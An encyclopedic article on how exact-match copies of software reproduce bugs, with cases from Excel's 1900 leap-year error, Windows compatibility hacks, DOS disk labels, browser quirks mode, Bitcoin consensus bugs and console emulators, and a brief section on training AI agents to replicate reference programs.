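# Bugs and Unintended Behavior in Software Copied by Exact Matching

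## Intended behavior, actual behavior and exact matching

Exact matching is a rule for judging a copy of a computer program. A tester runs the copy and the original, called the reference program, on the same inputs and accepts the copy only if the observed outputs are identical. Programmers have followed similar rules for decades, for instance when moving an old system to a new language or making one company's product open another's files. More recently, AI developers have started using exact matching to train and grade AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing and running code.

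Existing programs contain mistakes, and a copy that matches its reference program everywhere repeats all of them. If the copy corrects one, it fails to match the reference at that point. Whether this is good or bad depends on what the program was supposed to do, which is often hard to establish.

### A day that never existed

Spreadsheets store dates as numbers. Microsoft Excel counts 1 January 1900 as day 1 and adds one for each day after that, so users can find the time between two dates by subtraction. Excel took this scheme, including an error, from Lotus 1-2-3, which held nearly the whole spreadsheet market when Excel appeared. Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year* gives the Gregorian rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February. Lotus 1-2-3 counted that date as day 60 anyway, and Excel still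 does.

Suppose a programmer is writing a new spreadsheet program that must match Excel exactly. For day 59, the program must return 28 February 1900, which is correct. For day 60, it must return 29 February 1900, although a correct calendar with the same starting point gives 1 March. For day 61, it must return 1 March instead of 2 March, and every later date must also be one day behind the correct one.

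Another way to get the calendar right is to keep the day numbers of modern dates and change the start date. LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet, and Google Sheets both count 31 December 1899 as day 1. For excelatfinance's *xlf Spreadsheet date comparisons* (2015), a tester opened the same file of day numbers in Excel and both of these programs. Only Excel showed a 29 February 1900, and all three agreed from 1 March 1900 onward.

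| Day number | Excel (what an exact match must return) | Correct calendar, day 1 = 1 January 1900 | Correct calendar, day 1 = 31 December 1899 (Calc, Google Sheets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 28 February 1900, "Tuesday" | 28 February 1900, Wednesday | 27 February 1900, Tuesday |
| 60 | 29 February 1900, "Wednesday" | 1 March 1900, Thursday | 28 February 1900, Wednesday |
| 61 | 1 March 1900, Thursday | 2 March 1900, Friday | 1 March 1900, Thursday |
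| 39013 | 23 October 2006, Monday | 24 October 2006, Tuesday | 23 October 2006, Monday |

The weekdays in quotation marks are wrong. 28 February 1900 was a Wednesday and 1 March was a Thursday. Excel gets 1 March right, but it assigns Wednesday to the false 29 February, so every earlier date in 1900 is one weekday too early. Excel's WEEKDAY function numbers the days starting with Sunday as 1, which is the default in docx4java's *WEEKDAY*, and an exact match must return 3, 4 and 5 for days 59, 60 and 61. A correct calendar with the same starting point returns 4, 5 and 6. Calc also returns 3, 4 and 5, because its day 59 is 27 February, which was a Tuesday. A tester who entered day numbers and compared only weekdays would therefore find no difference between Excel and Calc.

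### From error to requirement

Microsoft explains in *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* that the assumption made leap years easier for Lotus 1-2-3 to handle and did almost no harm. Excel and Multiplan, an earlier Microsoft spreadsheet, adopted it so that users could move worksheets between programs. Microsoft says it could correct the behavior, but that the disadvantages would outweigh the advantages. It says the only problem with leaving the behavior uncorrected is wrong weekdays for dates before 1 March 1900, but subtracting 28 February 1900 from 1 March 1900 also gives 2 instead of 1.

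The explanation has hardly changed in decades. Microsoft's *XL*, a 1998 version of the article, already covered every Excel release from 2.x on. PC Gamer's *Today I learned that Excel incorrectly assumes 1900 was a leap year* reported that both the behavior and the article were still in place in 2026.

People at Microsoft have not agreed on whether to call it a bug, though. The article's title uses the word "incorrectly" for Excel's assumption that 1900 was a leap year. Brian Jones, who worked on the Office file formats, replied to critics in Microsoft's *SpreadsheetML Dates* (2006) that it was "purposely designed into Excel since the beginning". A passage quoted in Microsoft's *Sophie's choice in software development* describes it as a true bug in Lotus 1-2-3 but "by design" in Excel.

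It is also uncertain whether the Lotus bug was unintended. In Joel on Software's *My First BillG Review* (2006), Joel Spolsky, who joined the Excel team in 1991, recalls asking a longer-serving developer, Ed Fries, about the missing day. Fries thought the Lotus bug was "probably an intentional one". Lotus 1-2-3 had to fit into 640 kilobytes of memory, and a program that ignores the century rule can recognize a leap year by checking that the last two binary digits of the year are zero. This shortcut gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. But Fries worked at Microsoft and was guessing. The Lotus programmers may have chosen the shortcut knowingly or may have forgotten that 1900 was not a leap year.

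In 2006 the behavior, previously described in support articles, became part of a standard, Office Open XML, the published file format that Microsoft's Office programs use. docx4java's *Date Representation* reproduces the standard's rule that a program using the 1900 system "shall treat 1900 as though it was a leap year". The rule also requires the wrong weekdays for January and February. A program written to the standard would therefore be wrong to return 1 March for day 60.

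In an October 2006 post kept at dotat.at, Rob Weir of IBM objected to seeing a bug "promoted into a requirement". He did not mind Excel keeping the bug, but he wanted the file to contain correct dates, with Excel adding or subtracting a day as it loaded and saved. One reader pointed out that users' formulas can contain day numbers as plain numbers, and software cannot reliably tell which numbers stand for dates. In a draft in OASIS's *3.3.3 Date and DateTime*, the committee behind the rival OpenDocument format said that programs could reproduce the bug for compatibility "but should not". A LibreOffice developer likewise refused to simulate "wrong calendaring" after a user reported typing 11 January 1900 in Calc, saving the sheet in Excel's format, and seeing 12 January on opening it in Excel.

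The 2008 international edition of Office Open XML included a setting for choosing a calendar without the false day, but Office 2010 ignored it, according to Microsoft's implementation notes.

### Bugs, quirks and undefined behavior

A program's intended, documented and actual behavior can differ. Intended behavior is what its developers or users want it to do. Documented behavior is what a manual, specification or standard describes. Actual behavior is what the program does when it runs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates them in much the same way. It says a system can fail by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not adequately describe what people wanted, so a program that matches its documentation may still be wrong.

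Intended behavior is the hardest of the three to determine. Testers can run a program and read its documentation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* observes that they would need access to the mental states of the people involved to check a specification against intentions. Those people may also disagree, or may never have thought about a particular case.

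A bug is behavior that departs from the intended behavior. A quirk is undocumented behavior that may or may not have been intended. Excel's treatment of day 0 is a plausible example. The standard starts at day 1 and classes anything lower as ill-formed, but Excel displays day 0 as "0 January 1900", and the output doesn't show whether this was intended. Bug compatibility means deliberately reproducing another system's bugs so that whatever depends on them keeps working, as Excel's developers did with day 60.

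Behavior is undefined when a programming language doesn't guarantee a result. The standard for C, in which much older software is written, has many cases where it "imposes no requirements" on the result. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a 2025 draft for the C standards committee, gives the example of a program that multiplies a number by 4 and then divides by 4. If the number is 2,000,000,000, stored as a signed 32-bit integer, the product is too large to store, and C leaves the outcome open. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, may cancel the two steps, so that the program returns 2,000,000,000. If the program instead does the multiplication on ordinary hardware, where oversized results wrap around, it returns −147,483,648. C allows both results. C also has implementation-defined behavior, where the compiler's makers may choose the result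 but must document it and keep to it.

Exact matching can therefore require the copy to reproduce an accident of compilation. The compiled reference program returns one of those two numbers, and the copy has to return the same one, although the language requires neither. Recompiling the reference program with different settings could change which number is correct.

### The reference program as judge

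In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares real oracles with the ground truth, a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right answer and is available only in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right.

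In exact matching the reference program is the oracle. Write R(x) for its output on an input x, C(x) for the copy's output and I(x) for the intended output. The copy passes on a set of test inputs T if

C(x) = R(x) for every x in T.

A bug is an input where R(x) ≠ I(x). At such an input the copy can agree with the reference program or with the intention, but not both, so it must reproduce the bug to get a perfect score on tests that reach it. Whether day 60 is a bug depends on what I is. If the intention is to follow the Gregorian calendar, the oracle accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one, so it is neither sound nor complete. If the intention is to read Lotus worksheets without changing them, then I(60) = R(60) and the oracle makes no error.

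Matching on T does not constrain what the copy does with inputs outside T. The standard's day numbers run from 1 to 2,958,465, the last day of the year 9999. Calc and Excel show different dates for only 60 of them, about 0.002 percent, so a test of 1,000 day numbers picked at random would have roughly a 2 percent chance of including one. A copy that drops the false day but keeps 1 January 1900 as day 1 disagrees with Excel on all 2,958,406 numbers from 60 up, so it would almost certainly fail on the first number tested. Calc and this copy both follow the Gregorian calendar. An exact-match score is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes a copy has corrected, because correcting one mistake can change almost none of the outputs or almost all of them.

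Testing every day number would still not settle whether day 60 is a bug. A Lotus programmer may have forgotten the century rule, or known it and ignored it to save memory. Excel's programmers knew the rule and wanted compatible worksheets. The outputs are the same in each case, so they cannot be used to tell these explanations apart. They also do not determine what the error is. Jones suggested, "only half kidding", that the count could be taken to start on 31 December 1899, with a bug affecting only the dates before March 1900. Calc's repair would then be the right one. If the count starts on 1 January 1900, the right repair shifts every date from March 1900 onward. A programmer or an agent who sees only the outputs has to guess which start date was meant before correcting the error. The evidence that helps, such as Microsoft's article, the standard or Fries's recollection, is all outside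 the program.

*Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) distinguishes a specification from a theory by what a person changes when a statement and a program disagree. Suppose the statement is "1900 has 365 days". Someone who holds it as a specification of Excel will respond to day 60, the false leap day, by changing Excel. Someone who holds it as a theory of what Excel does will drop the statement and keep Excel as it is. The two differ only in their attitude to the statement. People who match a program exactly decide in advance to keep its behavior and drop any statement that contradicts it. If they can't see the code, they start with a theory of the program and revise it whenever an output contradicts it. They then use that theory, which by now includes the false leap year, as the specification for the copy.

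### Matching as a training objective

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, proposed making this kind of copying a main source of practice for AI models. They call it replication training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scored well. The agent receives a detailed specification and a reference implementation, and is rewarded for producing a program that behaves identically to the reference. The approach is attractive because existing software is plentiful and the grading is objective. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take substantial engineering effort and that exact replication is unusual in everyday software work, outside jobs such as porting and rewriting old systems. Where the specification and the reference implementation disagree, the agent is rewarded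 for matching the implementation. An agent reproducing Excel, for example, would earn its reward for giving 29 February 1900 as the day after 28 February, and lose it for giving the correct date, 1 March.

An agent rewarded in this way may learn to copy flaws, which could be either a defect of the objective or its purpose. A copy of Excel that moved every date by a day would be useless to an accountant with thirty years of worksheets. But a faithful copy would give a historian the wrong weekday for a letter written in January 1900, and the tests would count that answer as correct.

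## Why engineers reproduce bugs on purpose

Excel kept the false leap day because its users had worksheets that already relied on it. Many other bugs have become requirements in much the same way. After a developer ships a program with a bug, other people write software or save files that depend on the bug. If the developer later fixes it, their software breaks, and the fix looks to them like a new bug.

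### Hyrum's law

While maintaining Google's core C++ libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call, software engineer Hyrum Wright found that even the simplest change could make some distant system fail. A library's developers promise certain behavior through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions that other programs may use. Wright observed that with enough users these promises stop mattering, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Titus Winters, also at Google, named this Hyrum's law. It applies to speed as well as outputs, since users of a library that happens to be fast come to need that speed even though nobody promised it.

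Research on software updates broadly supports Wright. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies and concluded that programs often rely on behavior that a library's developers never intended. Updates whose version numbers mark them as safe routinely break such programs. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study of npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, in which 68.1 percent of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked were changes in behavior. It also cites a study in which changes to default settings in the machine-learning library Scikit-Learn affected 35 percent of the programs examined. These figures include deliberate redesigns, so they don't show how often a bug fix alone breaks a program.

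The "somebody" in the law may be very few people. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) covered 3,061 C and C++ programs and found that, for most libraries, average usage of the API was below 40 percent. It also discusses earlier work on 94 Java libraries, some of which had so many users that every part was in use. Most of those libraries could still have been much smaller and met the needs of most of their users. But counting the functions a program calls is only a rough guide to dependence, because a program that calls a single function may still rely on a bug in it.

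### SimCity and the Windows 95 heap

Reading freed memory is a common bug of this kind, and in C it is undefined behavior. A program requests a block of memory from the operating system and frees it, or gives it back, when finished. The system can then use the block for something else, so a program that reads it afterwards may find anything there.

The Windows version of SimCity read memory after freeing it. Its author, Jon Ross, told Joel Spolsky about the mistake, and Spolsky recounts it in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter II*. The game ran well on Windows 3.x because the freed block still held its old contents, but it failed on test versions of Windows 95. Microsoft's engineers traced the problem and added code to Windows 95 that checks whether SimCity is running and, if so, switches to a special memory mode that doesn't free blocks right away.

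Microsoft could have left the game broken and told its publisher to fix it. Raymond Chen, who worked on game compatibility for Windows 95, explains in Microsoft's *Why not just block the apps that rely on undocumented behavior?* why that rarely worked. Chen telephoned one game company after another and found that none of them cared, since a game sold for only a few months. Some no longer had the source code. Nearly every corporate customer in a Microsoft survey had at least one program that had to keep running or the company would not upgrade. Often an employee who had since left had written it. (The introduction to a reprint of Chen's essay has a slightly different SimCity story, in which the bug was harmless on DOS and appeared on Windows. Both versions are second-hand, and they agree on the bug itself.)

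Later versions of Windows include a more general remedy called EmulateHeap. The heap is the memory from which programs request blocks, and the heap manager decides which block each program gets. In Microsoft's *Windows Confidential*, Chen describes programs that free two blocks, request a third, and rely on it having the first one's address, as it would on Windows 95. Others write past the end of a block, which did no harm on Windows 95 because it kept nothing important there. To reproduce the behavior these programs depend on, Microsoft's engineers recompiled the Windows 95 heap manager and put it inside newer versions of Windows, which switch to it for chosen programs.

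Chen does not think the old heap manager was better than its successors. A programmer in 1995 would have noticed any bug that crashed on Windows 95 and fixed it before release, so the bugs that survived were the ones that Windows 95 happened to hide. A different heap manager would have hidden different ones. By the time someone replaces a system, the software written for it already depends on its accidental behavior.

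### Disk labels in DOS

A bug can persist in files as well as in programs. Under DOS, the PC operating system that Microsoft and IBM sold before Windows, the first sector of a disk normally holds a table describing the disk's layout, including the size of a cluster, the unit in which DOS allocates space to files. An eight-character label next to the table names the program that formatted the disk.

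Some early versions of DOS wrote wrong values in the table. OS/2 Museum, a site on the history of PC software, reports a floppy disk from DOS 2.0 whose table gave two sectors per cluster when the disk had one. Such errors did little harm at first, because DOS could recognize the few floppy formats in another way. But when Microsoft added 3½-inch floppies, DOS had to start using the table, which exposed the errors. Correcting the formatting program would not have repaired the disks that people already owned, so Microsoft made DOS check the version number in the label. If the number was too old, DOS ignored the table and calculated the layout itself.

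This workaround made MS-DOS misread disks that had nothing wrong with them. For seasip.info's *On OEM IDs* (2006), John Elliott formatted a 126-megabyte partition with DR-DOS 7.03, a rival system, and saved some text files on it. MS-DOS then showed scrambled files or could not read the folder at all. DR-DOS had used 4-kilobyte clusters and recorded that size correctly in a table on the disk, but MS-DOS ignored the table and calculated 2 kilobytes. When Elliott changed only the label, to one that IBM's DOS 3.3 would have written, the files became readable.

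Elliott then examined the machine code. MS-DOS tests whether the version number in the label is below 3.1, but DR-DOS had put spaces where the first digit and the point should be, so version 7 counted as older than 3.1. The test itself also has a bug. It compares two of the characters in reverse order, so it accepts "MSDOS5.0" but rejects the same label with a space instead of the point, although 5 is greater than 3 either way.

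Programmers disagree about how much of this was necessary. OS/2 Museum blames every DOS version from 2.0 to 3.1 for bad tables. De Boyne Pollard (2006), in *The meaning and use of the OEM Name field*, blames only IBM's version 3.0 and argues that a single test for that label would have been enough. Microsoft and IBM instead wrote a different test for almost every release. By de Boyne Pollard's count, the only label that passes all of these tests is the one written by IBM's DOS 2.0, which OS/2 Museum includes among the versions with the bug.

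Other companies' software came to depend on the labels too. MS-DOS 6 still wrote "MSDOS5.0" on its disks, and Microsoft's *MS-DOS 6 and 6.2 Boot-Sector Identification Tag Is "MSDOS5.0"* gives compatibility with third-party programs as the reason.

### Web pages that nobody will rewrite

An operating system company can at least list popular programs and test them, but browser makers have to display billions of pages, many of which nobody maintains anymore.

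In the late 1990s, web designers adjusted their pages until they looked right in current browsers, which often departed from the published standards. Suppose a designer made a box 200 pixels wide, with 20 pixels of padding and a 5-pixel border on each side. Under CSS, the standard for page layout, the 200 pixels cover only the contents, so the whole box takes up 250. Internet Explorer 5 for Windows included the padding and border in the 200. A browser that corrected this would have made the box 50 pixels wider and pushed other parts of the page out of place.

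Browser makers kept the old behavior alongside the standard one so that old pages would still display as intended. A modern page begins with a line called a doctype, which old pages usually lacked. If the doctype is missing or is one of certain old ones, the browser switches to quirks mode and imitates the mistakes of earlier browsers. Internet Explorer 6, for example, calculated box widths the old way in quirks mode and the standard way otherwise. In quirks mode, current browsers still read a width of "100" as 100 pixels, although the CSS standard requires them to ignore it because it has no unit.

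Designers put modern doctypes on pages they had tested only in Internet Explorer 6, so the doctype did not reliably show which pages depended on the old behavior. Internet Explorer 7 followed the standards more closely, so it displayed some of these pages incorrectly. Microsoft then proposed that Internet Explorer 8 display pages as version 7 had, unless the page's author asked for the newer behavior. Critics objected that this would hold the web to version 7's behavior, and in 2008 Microsoft dropped the plan to make the old behavior the default.

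Old versions of the HTML standard, which defines the language of web pages, also specified little about how to handle pages containing errors. Suppose an author starts bold text, starts italics inside it, then ends the bold before the italics. The old versions forbade this but did not specify what browsers should display, so browser makers studied and copied one another's products. The current standard's writers also studied existing browsers and turned the behavior they found into rules. A browser must now show the overlapping words in bold italics and the rest of the italic text in italics only. Browsers that follow the rules will handle every faulty page the same way, and makers of new browsers can learn the behavior by reading the standard.

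Sometimes those rules have to satisfy pages with opposite needs. Internet Explorer gave a page's JavaScript code a list of everything on the page, called document.all. Some pages used the list without checking that it existed, so they broke in browsers without it. Other pages checked for the list and, if it existed, ran code that worked only in Internet Explorer. The standard therefore requires browsers to provide a working list that appears not to exist when a script tests for it. The standard describes this as a "willful violation" of JavaScript's rules.

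### A bug that every Bitcoin node must share

In Bitcoin, a digital currency, thousands of computers called nodes each keep a copy of the record of payments. Transactions arrive in blocks, and each block builds on the one before it. Every node checks each block independently and rejects it if any transaction breaks the rules. If one node accepts a transaction that another rejects, the second node also rejects the block containing it and every block built on top, so the two end up with different records of who owns what.

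An account's owners may require each payment to have signatures matching any two of three public keys. To check them, a node puts items on a stack, a list from which it removes the top item first, and runs an instruction called OP_CHECKMULTISIG. The instruction should remove seven items: the number 3, three keys, the number 2 and two signatures. Because of a mistake in the original software, it removes eight, so people who make such payments put an extra, unused item at the bottom of the stack.

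Suppose one node's programmer corrects the count to seven. That node will now accept a payment without the extra item, while all the others will run out of items and reject it. The corrected node will also reject ordinary multi-signature payments in Bitcoin's newer formats that every other node accepts. These formats require exactly one item to be left on the stack at the end, and the corrected node would leave the extra item there too.

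Developers have made the bug less harmful without removing it. The extra item could once be anything, so a stranger passing a payment along could replace it and change the payment's identifier. Since 2017, nodes have required the item to be empty. Nodes running older software still accepted every payment that met this stricter rule, whereas removing the item would have required everyone to change at once.

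Bitcoin's developers have even restored a bug they had removed by accident. Version 0.8 of the main software, released in 2013, used a new database. That March, someone produced a block that touched more records than the old database could lock at once. Nodes running version 0.8 accepted the block, many older ones could not process it, and the blockchain split in two. Nobody had intended the old limit as a rule of Bitcoin, and hardly anyone knew about it. The largest producers of blocks nevertheless went back to version 0.7 so that the network could agree again on a blockchain that the older nodes accepted. The developers then added a limit to version 0.8.1 that would expire in May, to give people time to upgrade.

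An independent implementation can go wrong without any bug in the original. btcd is a Bitcoin node written separately from the main software, Bitcoin Core. In October 2022 a developer broadcast a payment whose conditions required 998 of 999 possible signatures. The payment was of a new type, for which an upgrade the year before had removed the 10,000-byte limit on such conditions, and Bitcoin Core accepted it. btcd's developers had updated the code that enforces the rules, but the code that decodes blocks still had a limit of about 11,000 bytes. btcd nodes could not read the block containing the payment and stopped following the chain. Many computers running LND, a program for faster Bitcoin payments, also stopped following it because LND used the same decoding code. The developers released a fix within hours, but on 1 November another unusual payment exceeded a different limit in that code.

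btcd had matched Bitcoin Core on the blocks it had seen until then. In most software, a difference on such a rare input would matter to almost nobody. In Bitcoin anyone can submit a payment, and every node must judge it, so a single person was able to turn an obscure difference into a failure across the network.

### What the copying costs

Each of these remedies leaves more code to maintain. Windows contains an extra heap manager, browsers have a second set of layout rules, and DOS gained a test that corrupted other companies' disks. Keeping the old behavior can also block improvements. Chen notes that EmulateHeap has to turn off newer features, such as one that reduces wasted space between blocks, because they would disturb the coincidences that old programs rely on.

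Bugs also make work for people who build new products. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue this about protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 9413. They criticize a broad reading of an old maxim of Internet design, that software should be strict about what it sends and tolerant about what it receives. If existing software tolerates a mistake, whoever made it may never notice, and more programs that make the mistake come into use until every new program has to accommodate it.

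Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A browser opens a connection with a message that may contain optional items, called extensions, in any order. Some widely used servers cut the connection if the last extension was empty. The standard allowed such messages, but browser developers had to learn about the bug and put a non-empty extension last. Thomson and Schinazi point out that such adjustments become harder to find as the number of programs and bugs in use grows, and that only a privileged few can test against the whole Internet.

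Thomson and Schinazi recommend active maintenance. They say developers who find a faulty program should contact the people responsible for it, revise the standard where it is unclear, and in some cases make their own software refuse faulty messages with a clear error. They accept precisely defined tolerance, and cite HTML as a format in which some flexibility may help the people who write it. They mainly object to each developer guessing separately what to tolerate. Their advice assumes that the people who run the software can update it. The Internet Architecture Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the guidance applied so widely.

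Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, judges changes by how they affect users. Linux is an operating system kernel, the core program on which all others run. Its developers' first rule, according to Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, is "We don't cause regressions", which means that an update must not break what worked before. Leemhuis (2026), in *[PATCH v1] docs*, gathered Torvalds's statements on the subject because some developers kept questioning or ignoring the rule. In 2018 one of them defended a change because it had fixed a bug. Torvalds replied that "whether something was buggy or not DOES NOT MATTER". The program had worked for its user until the change, perhaps because the user had allowed for the bug.

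Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can still change the software that relies on the bug. Thomson and Schinazi write for developers who can often reach one another and send out updates. Chen was dealing with companies that had lost their source code. Torvalds wants people to be able to update the kernel without updating anything else, so he does not accept a fix in another program as a solution.

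### Dependence as the test

Torvalds's rule also allows more change than it seems to. He has said that developers may change an interface however they like "as long as nobody notices", and that a failing test counts as a regression only if some real use of the system breaks. Linux once included certain internal details in the list of numbers it reports about a running program. Its developers later hid those details by replacing them with zeros instead of removing the entries, so programs that read the list could still find the other entries in their usual places.

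By the same reasoning, a bug in any software is worth copying when something depends on it. SimCity depended on freed memory staying intact, so Windows 95 left that memory intact for SimCity and could reuse memory normally for other programs. Every Bitcoin node depends on every other node removing the eighth item, so no programmer can correct the count alone. Dependence can change over time. Torvalds makes an exception when users report a broken behavior only years later, because by then most people may rely on the new behavior, and restoring the old one would cause another regression. He makes another exception for serious security holes that developers cannot close without breaking someone's program.

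It is hard to tell whether anyone relies on a bug, because a program's outputs do not show who depends on them. Linux developers can make a change, wait for complaints and reverse it within days. A team replacing a bank's old system may not be able to undo a mistake, so it has to check stored files, connected programs and users' habits beforehand for anything that depends on the old behavior. Exact matching avoids this search, but it also reproduces bugs that nothing depends on.

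## Emulators and byte-for-byte decompilation

Most console games of the 1980s and 1990s will never get another update, so people who want to play them on a PC have to use an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator runs the machine code stored on the game's cartridge and is meant to respond to each instruction as the console would have. Thousands of these games depend on the console's behavior, including behavior that its makers never documented.

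Other hobbyists copy the games rather than the consoles. They write new source code for a game and revise it until it compiles to exactly the bytes on the cartridge. This match is much stronger than any emulator author can get, because it does not depend on which inputs somebody thought to test.

### Instructions, cycles and unconnected addresses

NESdev, a site for people who program the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), distinguishes an emulator's accuracy from its compatibility. A compatible emulator runs the games people already have, while an accurate one produces the same output as the console for "an arbitrary unknown program". NESticle, an emulator from the 1990s, ran many popular games without being very accurate.

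An emulator can match a console at several levels, and *AccuracyCoin*, by 100thCoin, provides 136 tests for the NES that cover all of them. The most basic level is the result of each instruction. For example, turning on a setting called the decimal flag changes how chips related to the NES processor add and subtract. An NES program can also turn the flag on, but sums must come out the same as before.

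The next level is timing, which programmers measure in cycles, the ticks of the processor's clock. One of the tests resets a timer in the sound hardware and checks a flag that the timer controls. The flag must still be off after 29,827 cycles and on after 29,828.

Emulators are also tested on effects that nobody designed as features. The processor reads memory through a set of shared wires, and some addresses have nothing connected to them. If a program reads one of these, no chip puts a value on the wires, so the processor usually reads whatever value was there last. Programmers call this open bus. For example, if an NES program loads a value from the unconnected hexadecimal address 5000, it gets 50, because that was the last part of the instruction to cross the wires, and an emulator that returns 0 fails the test.

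### A loop that ends by luck

In *State of Emulation III* (near.sh, 2010), Near, who wrote the Super Nintendo emulator bsnes, describes a game that needs open bus. The player has to hit a switch to finish level 6-1 of Speedy Gonzales, and for years, hitting it froze the game on every emulator.

The bug is in the game's code, which repeatedly reads an unconnected address and leaves the loop only when it gets a particular value. While the console draws the picture, it also transfers data automatically, which changes the value left on the wires. Eventually the game reads the address immediately after a transfer, gets the right value, and continues. An emulator therefore has to reproduce open bus, the transfers and their timing, or the loop never ends. The game's developers may never have known about the mistake, because the console masked it, much as the Windows 95 heap manager masked mistakes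 in PC programs.

An emulation error that doesn't freeze the game can go unnoticed. In Air Strike Patrol, the player's plane casts a shadow that shows where its bombs will land. The game produces the shadow by briefly changing the screen's brightness while the console is partway through drawing a line of the picture. Emulators drew each line all at once, at a single brightness, so the shadow was missing. Nobody had noticed, because the game seemed to play perfectly well, but it was harder without the shadow.

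### The price of accuracy

An emulator has to draw pixels one at a time to show that shadow. In *State of Emulation II* (near.sh, 2007), Near explained why bsnes still drew whole lines. The Super Nintendo draws about 15,750 lines a second, but its video hardware runs at about 10.75 million cycles a second. A straightforward pixel-by-pixel emulator would have to switch between simulating the main processor and the video hardware every cycle. On a mid-range Pentium 4, the switching alone would have taken more than 1.2 seconds for each second of play. Even the line-by-line version needed a Core 2, a fast processor at the time, to run at full speed.

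By then two testers had been through every commercial game that did not need extra chips in its cartridge, and Near had fixed every bug they found. Near still wanted to draw the screen one pixel at a time, out of love for the hardware, but expected it would not fix any games. Air Strike Patrol was one of the games that supposedly worked already.

Near had also predicted that drawing single pixels would make bsnes 200 to 300 percent slower. The finished version was only about 40 percent slower, because Near found a way to simulate the two parts separately and synchronize them only when necessary. A later account, near.sh's *State of Emulation IV* (2016), puts the loss at half of the emulator's performance. It also reports that Near thought no available PC could reproduce the delays of the SA-1, a second processor in some cartridges that has to wait whenever the main processor is using the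 same memory. Another emulator author had guessed that reproducing the SA-1 perfectly would take a 10-gigahertz PC. According to near.sh's *State of Emulation V* (2019), Near eventually got the delays about 99 percent right, with a speed loss of roughly 20 percent.

Near's forecasts were too pessimistic twice, but the pattern of "increasing costs and decreasing rewards" held. By 2020 Near could name only one game, Air Strike Patrol, that deliberately changed the picture partway through a line. bsnes went back to drawing whole lines by default for most games because this was much faster and players could not see a difference.

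### Asking the console

Official documentation does not cover effects like these, so emulator developers write small test programs and run them on a real console. near.sh's *Edge of Emulation* (2020) describes how Near did this for the Super Nintendo's main processor. A test program waits for a specific cycle within a video frame, runs a few chosen instructions and checks the result. It repeats the test one cycle later each time until the result changes. The result in the emulator has to change at the same cycle.

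This works only where a program can read the result. The console's video chips send their picture straight to the television socket, so a test program cannot inspect the pixels. At certain moments these chips also copy their settings into internal storage that no program can read. Near could sometimes estimate when they did this from the games. Full Throttle Racing changes the horizontal position of some text between about cycles 40 and 80 of a line, and the text appears correctly only if the chip has already copied part of the old position. The copy must therefore happen before cycle 40, but it could be at cycle 10 or cycle 39, and a wrong guess might cause errors in another game.

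Near compares the problem to solving 2x + y = 120, which has more than one solution, such as x = 30 and y = 60, or x = 10 and y = 100. Each correct picture gives one such equation, but with hundreds of unknowns. An emulator developer can therefore adjust the timings until every known game looks right and still have most of the timings wrong.

Tool-assisted speedruns provide another check on an emulator's accuracy. A tool-assisted speedrun is a list of button presses, prepared in an emulator, that finishes a game faster than a human player could. According to TASVideos, which publishes these runs, its members try them on real consoles by using a script to extract the presses from the emulator and a replay device to feed them to the console. If the emulator gets a delay wrong, a press can arrive too early or too late. The character may then miss a jump, and the remaining presses no longer fit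 what is happening in the game.

In a discussion on the site, an emulator author called Alyosha counted 502 current runs that had played out correctly on a console, 302 of them on the NES. Alyosha wrote that failed runs had prompted nearly all of the research on the Game Boy Advance in 2024, and that it was very hard to predict which details would matter. By late 2025, Alyosha had rewritten much of an NES emulator and reported that it passed 128 of the 131 tests then in AccuracyCoin.

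A run's success or failure on the console doesn't prove whether the emulator is accurate. Bigbass points out that Super Mario 64 runs made in an emulator with poor timing still work on the console because of how the game reads the controller. On the Super Nintendo, many runs fail at random, probably because the clock of its sound chip varies. But when a Super Mario Kart run failed only after many races, Alyosha suspected the emulator, since a sound-chip problem would normally have shown up sooner.

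Near notes that two consoles of the same model can give different outputs for the same inputs, so an emulator can't match every console exactly and its author has to settle for typical values. Some AccuracyCoin tests accept more than one answer.

### Patches for single games

A quicker way to get a game running is to write a special case for it. If a game crashes because the emulator's timing is off, the author can make the emulator recognize that game and run the processor faster. Near calls the result "whack-a-mole" emulation. Authors made fixes without checking them against a console, the fixes broke other games, and the fixes for those games sometimes broke the first one again.

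Some special cases never cause visible trouble. Donkey Kong Country 2 also depends on open bus, and in ZSNES, an old emulator without it, a barrel that the player should be able to steer spins forever. *Donkey Kong Country 2 and open bus* (Holwerda, 2025) quotes an analysis of how another emulator, Snes9x, first dealt with this, by making a few specific addresses return the values the game needed. That repaired the barrel and probably broke nothing else, but any other program that read a different unconnected address would still have got the wrong value.

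A patch for one game can look like a correct general rule. Uniracers writes to the memory for moving objects while the console is drawing, which Nintendo forbade. On a real console, the data always ends up at address 0218 (hexadecimal), and in 2007 nobody knew why. Near made bsnes send every such write to 0218, whatever the game, and admitted that this was essentially a patch for Uniracers. It produced the right result in the only known case, and Near replaced it after finding out what the hardware did.

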